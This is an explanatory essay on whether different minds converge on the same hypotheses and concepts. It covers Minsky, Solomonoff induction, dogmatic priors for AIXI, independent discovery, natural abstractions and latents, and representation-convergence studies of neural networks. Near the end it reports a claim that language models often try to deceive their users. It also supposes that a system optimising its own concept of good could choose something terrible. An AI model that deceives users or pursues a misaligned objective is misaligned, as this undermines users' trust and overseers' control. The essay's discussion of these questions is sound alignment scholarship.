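A shared list of hypotheses would be less of a coincidence if every mind tended to find the same ideas first. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought this was likely. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that people could talk to intelligent aliens, if the aliens cooperated, because both would have found the same simple ideas. His "sparseness principle" is that if two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will usually be identical.

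Minsky supports the principle with an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to explore all possible computing processes by listing Turing machines one by one, starting with those that have the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky expected machines that counted in a genuinely different way to appear only much later in the list, because they would have to be far more complicated.

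He had run into something similar as a schoolboy, when he tried to invent an arithmetic with a third sign besides plus and minus. Every multiplication table he made either gave wrong answers or lost its signs. Smaller changes to arithmetic also fail. If someone removes the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to become an even number, 7 and 9 have to change too, and the result is ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed. If someone makes 139 equal 145, then 6 equals zero and 4 + 5 equals 3, so the numbers no longer work for counting.

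Minsky's explanation is that a small set of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are very few small sets of rules. If one consequence were slightly different, usually no equally small set of rules would produce it. Evolution and learning both start with simple structures, so they should find the same few structures. This argument is mainly about methods, but reasoners who share methods will also share some beliefs. For example, two creatures that count in the same way will agree that seven and five make twelve.

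Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". He suspects that the ideas of objects, causes and goals are as isolated as arithmetic, but arithmetic is the only case he works through. He admits that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also admits that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy only because people's brains have complex machinery for it.

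Minsky's experiment was also very small. In one common notation, there are 64 Turing machines with one state, 20,736 with two and about 16.8 million with three. A search of a few thousand machines can show what turns up first, but it is weak evidence of what a mind would find after a long search. The search order also depends on the notation. Different basic operations would make different machines short, and Minsky doesn't report repeating the search in another notation.

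### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that covers every pattern a computer could produce. It treats each program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of the remaining programs.

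Suppose the data are 01 repeated ten times. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 ten times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the second needs extra bits to specify the number ten and the switch to 1s. If it is ten bits longer, it has 1/1024 of the first program's weight, so the predictor assigns a high probability to 0 as the next symbol.

A program's length depends on its language, so two predictors that use different languages give programs different starting weights. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* why this matters little for prediction. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other with a translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the shortest program for any pattern is at most 1,000 bits longer in one language than in the other. When a program generates the data, the length of the shortest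 program that does so limits how many wrong predictions Solomonoff's method can make. Changing the language raises that limit by at most a constant, however much data the predictor sees.

Because of the translator, each predictor also gives some weight to every pattern the other considers, which Clara did not do. Two such predictors who watch the same data should therefore end up with the same forecasts. This partly answers Miller and Sanchirico's objection. The predictors do need a common list of hypotheses, but the list contains everything computable, so they don't have to agree on a narrow one in advance.

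The guarantee is less useful over a limited time. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors. With an awkward enough language, it could be wrong for as long as it is used. The constant is an even bigger problem for Minsky's argument, because that argument is about the simplest processes. A translator of 1,000 bits makes little difference to a pattern that takes a billion bits to describe, but it could completely reorder machines that take only a few dozen. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full, since it would have to consider every possible program, including ones that never finish. Real reasoners can at best approximate it, and they may do so in different ways.

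### Agents that choose their own evidence

Anna and Ben watched the same tosses, and nothing they did could affect the coin. But an agent that acts partly determines what evidence it will see. Hutter designed a theoretical agent of this kind, called AIXI, which gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Leike and Hutter's main result is that the choice of language can make a permanent difference for AIXI.

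They show this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior, in four steps.

1. Choose any computable rule for acting, however bad.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives it zero reward forever after the first time it breaks the rule. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Give this environment, say, 100 times the weight of an ordinary prior over all computable environments.
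4. Let the agent act.

As long as the agent follows the rule, the trap produces the observations the ordinary prior would predict, so nothing the agent sees makes the trap less likely. If rewards range from 0 to 1, breaking the rule has an expected value of less than 0.01, because the agent is about 99% sure that breaking it leads to hell. The agent will therefore follow the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, if the agent earns a reward for each correct prediction and the rule is to get only every third one right, it will keep being right a third of the time, even though random guessing would make it right half the time.

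The agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly, and is wrong only about what would happen if it behaved differently. Two agents that follow different rules could each predict the results of their own behaviour very well and still disagree forever about which rule leads to hell. They disagree because they never see the same evidence, even though neither gives zero probability to anything the other believes. Similarly, a person who is sure that an edible mushroom is deadly won't eat it, so she never learns that she is wrong.

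A tiny change in language can produce this behaviour. In the example above, an ordinary program needs at most about seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. Translating a program from the dogmatic language into the ordinary one takes more bits, because the description has to include the rule the agent follows. Someone might try to exclude dogmatic languages by requiring short translations to and from a standard language, but Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard.

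These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural. They prove that such priors exist, which doesn't show that evolution or training would produce one. There are also exceptions. The threat of hell can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. In some environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks far enough ahead will learn to act well. In other environments, designers can make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile, but it then has to try actions it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous.

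People often avoid this trap by watching someone else eat the mushroom. Reasoners who share evidence this way should agree more than isolated ones, but their agreement is weaker evidence that each would have reached the same belief alone.

### Independent discoveries

History offers some evidence about how often people reach the same conclusion independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any single inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives some of the best-known examples. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin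 and Alfred Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time.

In 1961, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple one, made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Most people had assumed that independent discoveries were the oddity. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) points out that people had also repeatedly rediscovered the significance of multiple discoveries.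 Merton's partial list of these people includes Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

Ogburn and Thomas counted discoveries that were made more than once, but their total can't show how common such discoveries are without the number that were made only once. Merton could reply that publication prevents most repeat discoveries, because scientists stop working on a problem when someone else announces the answer. That is plausible, but it makes his hypothesis difficult to test. Cavendish is a useful case because he left results unpublished, so other people kept working on the same problems.

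The more serious objection is that the discoverers had a lot in common. Darwin and Wallace were both English naturalists who had travelled in the tropics, and both had read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. Newton and Leibniz drew on the same European mathematics of curves and areas. Merton accepts this and makes it central to his explanation. He thinks discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the same problem. Scientists who work far apart are still, in his words, responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces". His evidence is strong against the idea that discoveries depend on individual geniuses, but much weaker on whether reasoners would converge if they started from different knowledge and cared about different problems.

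Societies with little or no contact are a better test. The Maya, for example, developed a written number system with a zero independently of mathematicians in India. This fits Minsky's view, but arithmetic is where he expected agreement to be easiest. Both peoples also had human brains and ten fingers. Comparing humans with each other can't show whether they agree because they are general reasoners or because they are human, which is one reason researchers compare neural networks with each other and with brains.

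### Whether science could have gone another way

Some philosophers and historians think science could have been just as successful with different content. Ian Hacking discusses this view in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). His main example is the argument by Andrew Pickering, a historian of particle physics, that physicists could have developed an equally good physics without quarks. In Pickering's account, physicists in the 1970s chose which experiments, instruments and theories to pursue, and each choice made some later results easier to get than others. Other choices might have led to different machines, different data, and theories that fitted those data equally well.

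Quantum mechanics is a more specific case. In the 1950s David Bohm developed a version in which particles always have definite positions. It makes the same predictions as the standard theory for ordinary experiments but gives a very different account of the world. The philosopher James Cushing argued in the 1990s that physicists might have adopted something like Bohm's theory first if events in the 1920s had happened in a different order. If he is right, two scientific communities could make the same predictions from incompatible explanations, as Anna and Ben do with their bottles of medicine.

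People who think scientific results are inevitable often ask to see an alternative physics that works as well as ours. Their opponents reply that this is unfair, because thousands of people spent decades building our physics and nobody has put the same effort into a rival. The philosopher Léna Soler has examined how hard it would be to judge a rival even if someone produced one. It would have to be as successful as our physics, which is hard to measure if the two succeed at different tasks. It would also have to conflict with our physics, and two theories that seem to conflict may turn out to describe the same facts in different terms.

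None of this casts much doubt on the measurements that impressed Peirce. Pickering's argument is about which questions scientists pursue and which theories they build around the answers. Physicists with different theories would still need to get the speed of light right if they measured it. Hacking therefore asks whether two successful investigations must agree in their results if they are about roughly the same subject. Someone can answer yes and still think that another civilization might never have asked what is inside a proton, in which case it would have no beliefs about quarks to compare with ours.

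## Do different minds divide the world into the same concepts?

Two minds can agree or disagree about quarks only if both have the concept of a quark. A mind could in principle divide the world differently from people, perhaps with a concept for the left halves of trees but none for whole trees. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks that capable minds will mostly settle on the concepts people use, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and drops the rest. For example, the concept "tree" leaves out the position of each leaf.

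Wentworth's project announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), splits the hypothesis into three claims.

1. For most physical systems, a small summary holds all the information that matters far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth explains this mainly by chaos. Suppose some balls bounce around a sealed box without losing energy. Any uncertainty about their starting positions grows with every collision, until nobody can predict where a particular ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box never change, so an observer can still use them much later.

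Wentworth argues in a set of slides that something like claim 1 must often be true, or science would not work. The speed of a sled might depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but researchers can get consistent speeds by controlling about a dozen. This is good evidence that many systems have small summaries, although scientists tend to make progress on the problems where a few variables are enough. It is weaker evidence for claims 2 and 3, because the world might have small summaries that people have never noticed, or different minds might notice different ones.

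Wentworth proposes testing the first two claims by simulating a system in detail, computing which information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether there is little of that information and whether it matches human concepts. He would test the third by training a learner in a simulated world with known summaries and looking for those summaries inside the learner. He also hopes to prove theorems about which minds will learn which summaries.

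### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a kind of summary that different minds could share. A latent, such as the bias of a coin, is something a reasoner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural when it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
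- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose Anna and Ben's coin, which is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, is tossed 200 times. X₁ is the first hundred tosses and X₂ is the second hundred. The bias meets the first condition exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second hundred tosses from the first. It very nearly meets the second condition too. If Anna sees only one set of a hundred tosses and guesses that the coin is biased whenever she counts at least 67 heads, she will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

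Other summaries meet only one condition. The full record of the first hundred tosses meets the first, since someone who has it can learn nothing more about those tosses from the second hundred, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second hundred. The fact that the object is a coin meets the second, since it is obvious from either hundred, but it doesn't explain why many heads in one hundred make many heads in the other more likely.

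Temperature works like the coin's bias. Once the gas in a container has settled down, measuring any sizeable region gives the temperature of the whole. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in one region are almost no help in predicting those in a distant region.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. Suppose Anna thinks about the coin's bias, while Ben thinks about which factory made the coin and on which day. One factory makes only fair coins and the other only biased ones. Anyone who knows Ben's description can work out Anna's, but not the other way round, because the bias doesn't reveal the day. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Ben's latent is guaranteed to determine Anna's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

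The proof is short.

1. If Anna's latent is natural, each hundred tosses reveals it, so it is information that the two hundreds share.
2. Ben's latent makes the two hundreds independent, so it must contain everything they share, including Anna's latent.
3. In the other direction, Ben might use the full record of the first hundred tosses as his latent, or the full record of the second. For Anna's latent to follow from his in both cases, each hundred must be enough to reveal it, which is the redundancy condition.

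If Anna's and Ben's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they have the same concept under two names.

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts, that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the parts, and that the agents divide their observations into parts in the same way. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging forecasts provides roughly the first assumption. But agents who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the explanation, as Anna and Ben did about the two medicines with unreliable labels. Natural latents show which of their concepts are guaranteed to translate. The concept of which bottle holds the better medicine translates because a large batch of trials reveals the answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for whether the medicine in that bottle is A or B, which no number of trials can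 reveal.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone who records only whether most of 1,000 tosses came up heads. A person who sees another 1,000 tosses of the same coin is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that record, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias will have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the record.

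But natural latents do not always exist, and a mind may not use the ones that do. Ben could memorize the first hundred tosses and never think about bias. Anna could calculate the bias from what he knows, but he would not have the concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition about why minds would use natural latents. A system that can pass little information from one part of a problem to another would benefit from passing on the smallest summary that is good enough, which is the natural latent. A system that has to cope when one of its inputs fails would benefit from tracking information that all its inputs reveal. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, therefore separates the claim that many minds learn similar concepts from the claim that this mathematics describes those concepts.

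Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few uses of "dog" could refer to dogs, tails or things near the sofa, so a baby must have narrowed down the possible meanings before she heard the word. This is strong evidence that humans share concepts, but it may not apply to other kinds of minds, because babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

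### Dolphins and ichthyosaurs

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that minds come to share concepts the way distantly related animals come to share body shapes, by facing similar pressures in similar environments. Dolphins are mammals and ichthyosaurs were reptiles, but both look like sharks. All three evolved this shape separately because it lets an animal swim fast without wasting energy.

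The most widespread pressure is to save memory and computation. Describing an apple's atoms exactly would take roughly 10^25 quantities, but catching the apple takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of an object. Aliens of about our size might also have concepts of liquids, containers and tools, and those who studied Earth would learn about chairs, money and promises.

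So far Wentworth could agree, but the essay suggests that shared concepts depend more on the learner than he expects. The shark's shape depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one, and they look nothing like sharks. Similarly, a concept might depend on some feature of the minds that share it, and be absent from a mind built or trained differently.

The essay's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs but can mistake an apple for a toaster after a tiny change to the picture. The essay reports that Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required the answers to match. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, when a picture of a cloud was altered to pass as a mountain, the cloud gained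 a dark outline and its white became snow. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on a requirement that ordinary classifiers lack.

The same result also fits the natural abstractions hypothesis. A classifier that must give the same answer at every resolution has to rely on information that every resolution contains, which is close to the redundancy condition. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the ordinary classifiers had not found the natural concept and that the new training pushed them towards it.

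The hypotheses also differ less if nearly all minds face the necessary pressures. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis who replied to the essay said that the important pressures are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. The defender conceded that the hypothesis loses the strength that makes it interesting if minds must share much more than that before they share concepts.

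### Does the observer choose the concepts?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will develop a concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory can store a response to every situation and may need no concepts at all. The essay adds that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

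The essay's most careful example is a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. Two systems see the same grid, can flip the same squares, and must both use short programs. They differ only in their goals. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. The first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle".

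But the grid starts in a random pattern, so knowing one part of it doesn't help predict any other. A natural latent therefore has nothing to summarize, and the only structure comes from the scoring rules. The example shows that goals can supply concepts when the world does not, but it doesn't settle what happens in a world that has its own structure, such as gears, gases and trees. A commenter also pointed out that if both systems played on the same grid, the first would need the concepts "edge" and "middle" to predict what the second would do.

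In the main reply to the essay, another defender accepted that minds must share most of their environment to converge, but not that they need similar senses or goals. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Minds with different goals should also converge, provided that their goals reward general skills and they acquire those skills. The defender said that a failure to converge under different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. A game with 36 squares doesn't test this, because it rewards no general skills. A better test would be a long game whose players learn how to win only near the end, since until then they would all have reason to understand the board in general.

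Thermodynamics, the source of Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, also provides an objection. The exact state of a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule. Physicists group these exact states into broader classes, which is called coarse-graining, and the entropy of a gas depends on how many exact states are in its class. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so every class contains infinitely many states, and physicists get a finite number by dividing the possible states into small cells and counting the cells. Classical physics doesn't determine how to draw these cells or classes. It also implies that the entropy of the exact description stays constant as the gas evolves, and that only the coarse-grained entropy increases. The second law of thermodynamics, that entropy tends to increase, therefore seems to depend on how someone chose to describe the gas.

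The size of the cells matters less than the choice of classes. Smaller cells add the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given amount of gas, and experiments measure only differences in entropy. To see why the classes matter, suppose a wall separates two gases at the same temperature and pressure, and Ben has an instrument that can distinguish them but Anna doesn't. When someone removes the wall, Anna sees no change, while Ben sees the gases mix and their entropy rise. Only Ben could have used the mixing to drive a small engine. Each has the right concept of entropy for their instruments.

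Anna and Ben still can't choose their concepts freely. They agree about temperature and pressure throughout, and if Anna gets Ben's instrument, she will have a reason to adopt his distinction. Even someone who cares only about where one molecule will be in an hour can't do better than the usual summaries, because chaos magnifies the smallest error in her measurements. Defenders of natural abstractions accept that a being that could measure and track every molecule exactly would have no use for temperature. They claim that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be correct without a lot of computation. This makes the concepts relative to an observer's limits, but every physical observer has such limits.

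### Telling the hypotheses apart

Agreement between two similar networks about ordinary photographs can't show whether concepts are natural or only convergent, because both hypotheses predict it. A better experiment would put very different learners into one simulated world. The experimenters would first compute the world's small summaries, then vary the learners' designs, senses and goals, while ensuring that every goal rewards general skill. If concepts are natural, the learners should increasingly use the same summaries as they become more capable. If concepts are only convergent, even the most capable learners' concepts may still differ by design or training method.

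Experimenters could also search hard for cases on which two learners disagree. If both have the same concept of a mountain, the search should mostly turn up borderline cases, such as large hills. If their concepts merely overlap, it should turn up cases that one learner gets badly wrong, comparable to mistaking an apple for a toaster.

The main reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* also predicted that an environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that weaker agents use different subsets of it. If so, experimenters who gradually changed a learner's goal would see it switch from one concept to another without passing through a continuous range of concepts in between.

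All of these tests need a measure of capability that doesn't depend on the learners' concepts. Otherwise, a defender of convergence could dismiss any learner with strange concepts as not yet capable enough.

### Good and harm

Most of these examples are physical, but the important concepts for AI alignment include "good" and "harm". On these, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims only that natural abstractions are the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. A mind could have all of these concepts without having the concept of good.

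The concept of harm seems to combine physical facts with judgments about what people are entitled to. Many kinds of mind could recognize a broken leg as damage to a body. But whether a baker harms her rival by selling cheaper bread depends on what the rival was entitled to, which studying the bakeries won't settle.

An evaluative concept could qualify as a natural latent. If the people of a town share a moral standard and we divide them into two large groups, we can infer the standard from what either group praises and condemns. Once we know the standard, one group's judgments tell us little more about the other's. The standard is then roughly a natural latent, and any mind that needs to predict the townspeople has a reason to learn it. Another town might have a different standard, though, so the natural concept is "what these people call good". An anthropologist can learn that concept without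 adopting the town's standard.

The defender who replied to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly guessed that different kinds of agent would not robustly converge on "good", but allowed that the concept might be natural for an agent trying to predict humans. Another commenter thought human morality reflects the needs of intelligent primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not share it. If *Abstractions are not Natural* is right that concepts depend on goals, evaluative concepts should be among the least widely shared, although an agent that had to live alongside people might still need the concept of "harm" to predict them.

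*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open which kind of concept "good" is. It discusses Claude Opus 3, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, whose behaviour led some people to think it had learned a general and possibly natural concept of good. If they are right, the concept should hold up in new situations. If the concept is only convergent, the model might agree with people in very many cases and still differ from them in ways that appear when someone relies on it heavily.

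Davidad, an AI safety researcher, defends the more optimistic view in *Dialogue*, a written debate about whether there is a natural abstraction of good. He thinks language models came to grasp one sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. His opponent replies that neither humans nor language models have discovered one, and that anyone who had should be able to settle questions such as abortion and embryo selection. In response, Davidad gives abortion almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once the fetus could survive outside the womb. His opponent objects that most babies could not survive without their parents either. This disagreement doesn't refute Davidad, because most people might have failed to grasp the concept, as he believes. But his evidence is hard to check. He says talking to language models restored his confidence, admits this should make some readers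 suspicious, and thinks question-and-answer tests don't capture the concept at all.

He also concedes that language models often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who has grasped calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam. This comparison explains some bad behaviour, but a system can also understand a concept fully without being motivated by it. A con artist needs to understand very well what will hurt his victims, and the chess engine Lose evaluates positions exactly as well as Win does. People understand complete selfishness and complete altruism, but hardly anyone lives by either. None of the three views of concepts implies that a mind with the concept of good will try to be good.

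A shared concept could still make that easier. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a system's model of the world represented human values accurately enough, engineers could build a simpler mechanism around the model that "points" to that representation as the system's target. It adds that this plan is far from sufficient. The system would search for whatever best fits its own concept of good, and the same kind of search finds pictures of apples that a classifier confidently labels as toasters. If the system's concept is natural, the search should find things that people would also call good. But a concept that only overlaps with the human one could match people's judgments in every ordinary case and still lead the system to choose something terrible.

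## What trained models show about convergence

Researchers can test some of these ideas on neural networks by comparing how two networks encode the same inputs. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called its representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learned enough from either would recover the same world behind them.

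Most of today's language models have the same basic design, the transformer, and learned from much of the same internet text. That might also explain why they are alike, even if nothing about the world made them converge.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether the same inputs are close together in both. A number-by-number comparison wouldn't work, because one network may use 800 numbers per input and the other 4,000, in an arbitrary order. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

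1. Take 1,024 pictures, each with its caption.
2. For each picture, list the ten other pictures whose representations are closest to it in the vision model.
3. For its caption, list the ten other captions whose representations are closest to it in the language model.
4. Count how many items are on both lists, and divide by ten.
5. Average the result over all 1,024 pairs.

Two networks with identical neighbour lists would score 1, while unrelated networks would score about 0.01, since each list contains ten of the 1,023 other items.

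Huh and colleagues applied a version of this measure to 78 vision models with different designs, training methods and data. The models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of the weak models varied. Language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so a typical picture and its caption had between one and two neighbours in common out of ten. That is 16 times what chance would produce, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

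The result for language and vision is harder to explain by shared training data, since some of these models had seen only text and others only images. But that explanation is still possible, because people wrote the captions and took the photographs, and they tend to photograph the things they write about.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealized case. Suppose a network learns by distinguishing things that occur close together from things paired at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity of two things a and b equal, up to a constant, to

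log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If gulls and beaches each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is about 1.6. Now suppose every scene has exactly one photograph and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for photographs as for descriptions, so a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

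Real photographs and descriptions don't pair off one to one like this. "A dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs, and Huh and colleagues concede that no image could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together, as the proof would suggest. They also limit the hypothesis to systems trained for many tasks. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have very little in common.

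### Comparing scores with shuffled data

The similarity score between two networks can rise with their size even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. First, representations that contain more numbers have more accidental correlations, which raise the score. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons.

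Gröger and colleagues correct for both by measuring how high the score goes when the pairing is meaningless. They repeatedly shuffle the inputs so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and rerun the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. Only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed the threshold τ. A real score s becomes (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if it is below τ, so a perfect score is still 1.

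They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the inputs at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships" but not on the same overall arrangement, and name this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

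The correction may have removed some of the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level for shared neighbours is the same for every network, but for CKA it grows as a network spreads its representations over more dimensions. Suppose a small language model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the large model now has the lower similarity. The correction had a similar effect on LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta, turning a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers in the middle or at the end of the networks instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend in CKA kept its original direction.

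LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so a trend across them is weak evidence either way. More generally, shuffling is a good way to test whether two networks are more alike than chance would make them, but it is less reliable for telling which of two pairs is more alike when the pairs have different thresholds. Shi and colleagues therefore say that convergence on an overall arrangement remains an open question.

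Neither version of the correction accounts for shared training data. Shuffling breaks every link between the pictures and the captions, including any that exist only because people chose what to photograph and describe.

### Structure and distance

Gröger and colleagues' two measures differ in scale and in how they treat distance. Counting neighbours ignores how far away they are, while CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures to separate these two differences.

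| | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby inputs | Shared neighbours | Shared neighbours at matching distances |
| The whole set | Shared links in the spanning tree | Shared links of matching length |

The spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network, like the shortest set of roads that connects every town in a country. To compare two models, You et al. built a tree from each model's distances between inputs and counted the links that the trees shared. After they corrected for chance, models with more capacity generally shared more neighbours and more links. When they required the distances to match as well, both scores fell and rose less with capacity. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on the distances between them.

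The evidence about the whole set is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, just as the shortest road network always connects each town to the closest other town. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so the overlap between the trees mostly repeats the finding about shared neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models shared more of them.

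The requirement about distances was also very strict. You and colleagues give each shared link a weight of exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ (a different quantity from the threshold above) sets how much mismatch they tolerate. At their most tolerant setting, τ = 1, a link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight. At the middle setting, τ = 0.01, a 1% difference removes nearly two-thirds of the weight. Hardly any two independent measurements would agree closely enough to score well at that setting, so the low scores are unsurprising.

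Distances can also differ between networks that have learned the same thing. Shi and colleagues prove this for two simple learners trained on the same data with different objectives. With enough data, all the distances have the same order in both learners, but one learner compresses the long ones. If the first learner's squared distances to two objects are 1 and 2, the second learner's might be 1.26 and 1.73. Their neighbours and spanning trees match exactly, but CKA stays below 1 however much data they are trained on. In a second example, two copies of one simple network with different random starting values permanently keep different distances. These are proofs about toy models, and several of their predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on networks outside the proofs' assumptions. Still, the proofs show that a mismatch in distances doesn't always mean the networks disagree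 about the world.

### Broad categories and fine detail

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be a lorry because there is nothing closer, so two models can easily share that neighbour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. With so many to choose from, two models might make different but reasonable matches. A vision model might match a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match the first car's caption with a caption about the same make of car.

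The overlap between one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. On the same test, scores for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that each list contained the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They add that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was coarse as well.

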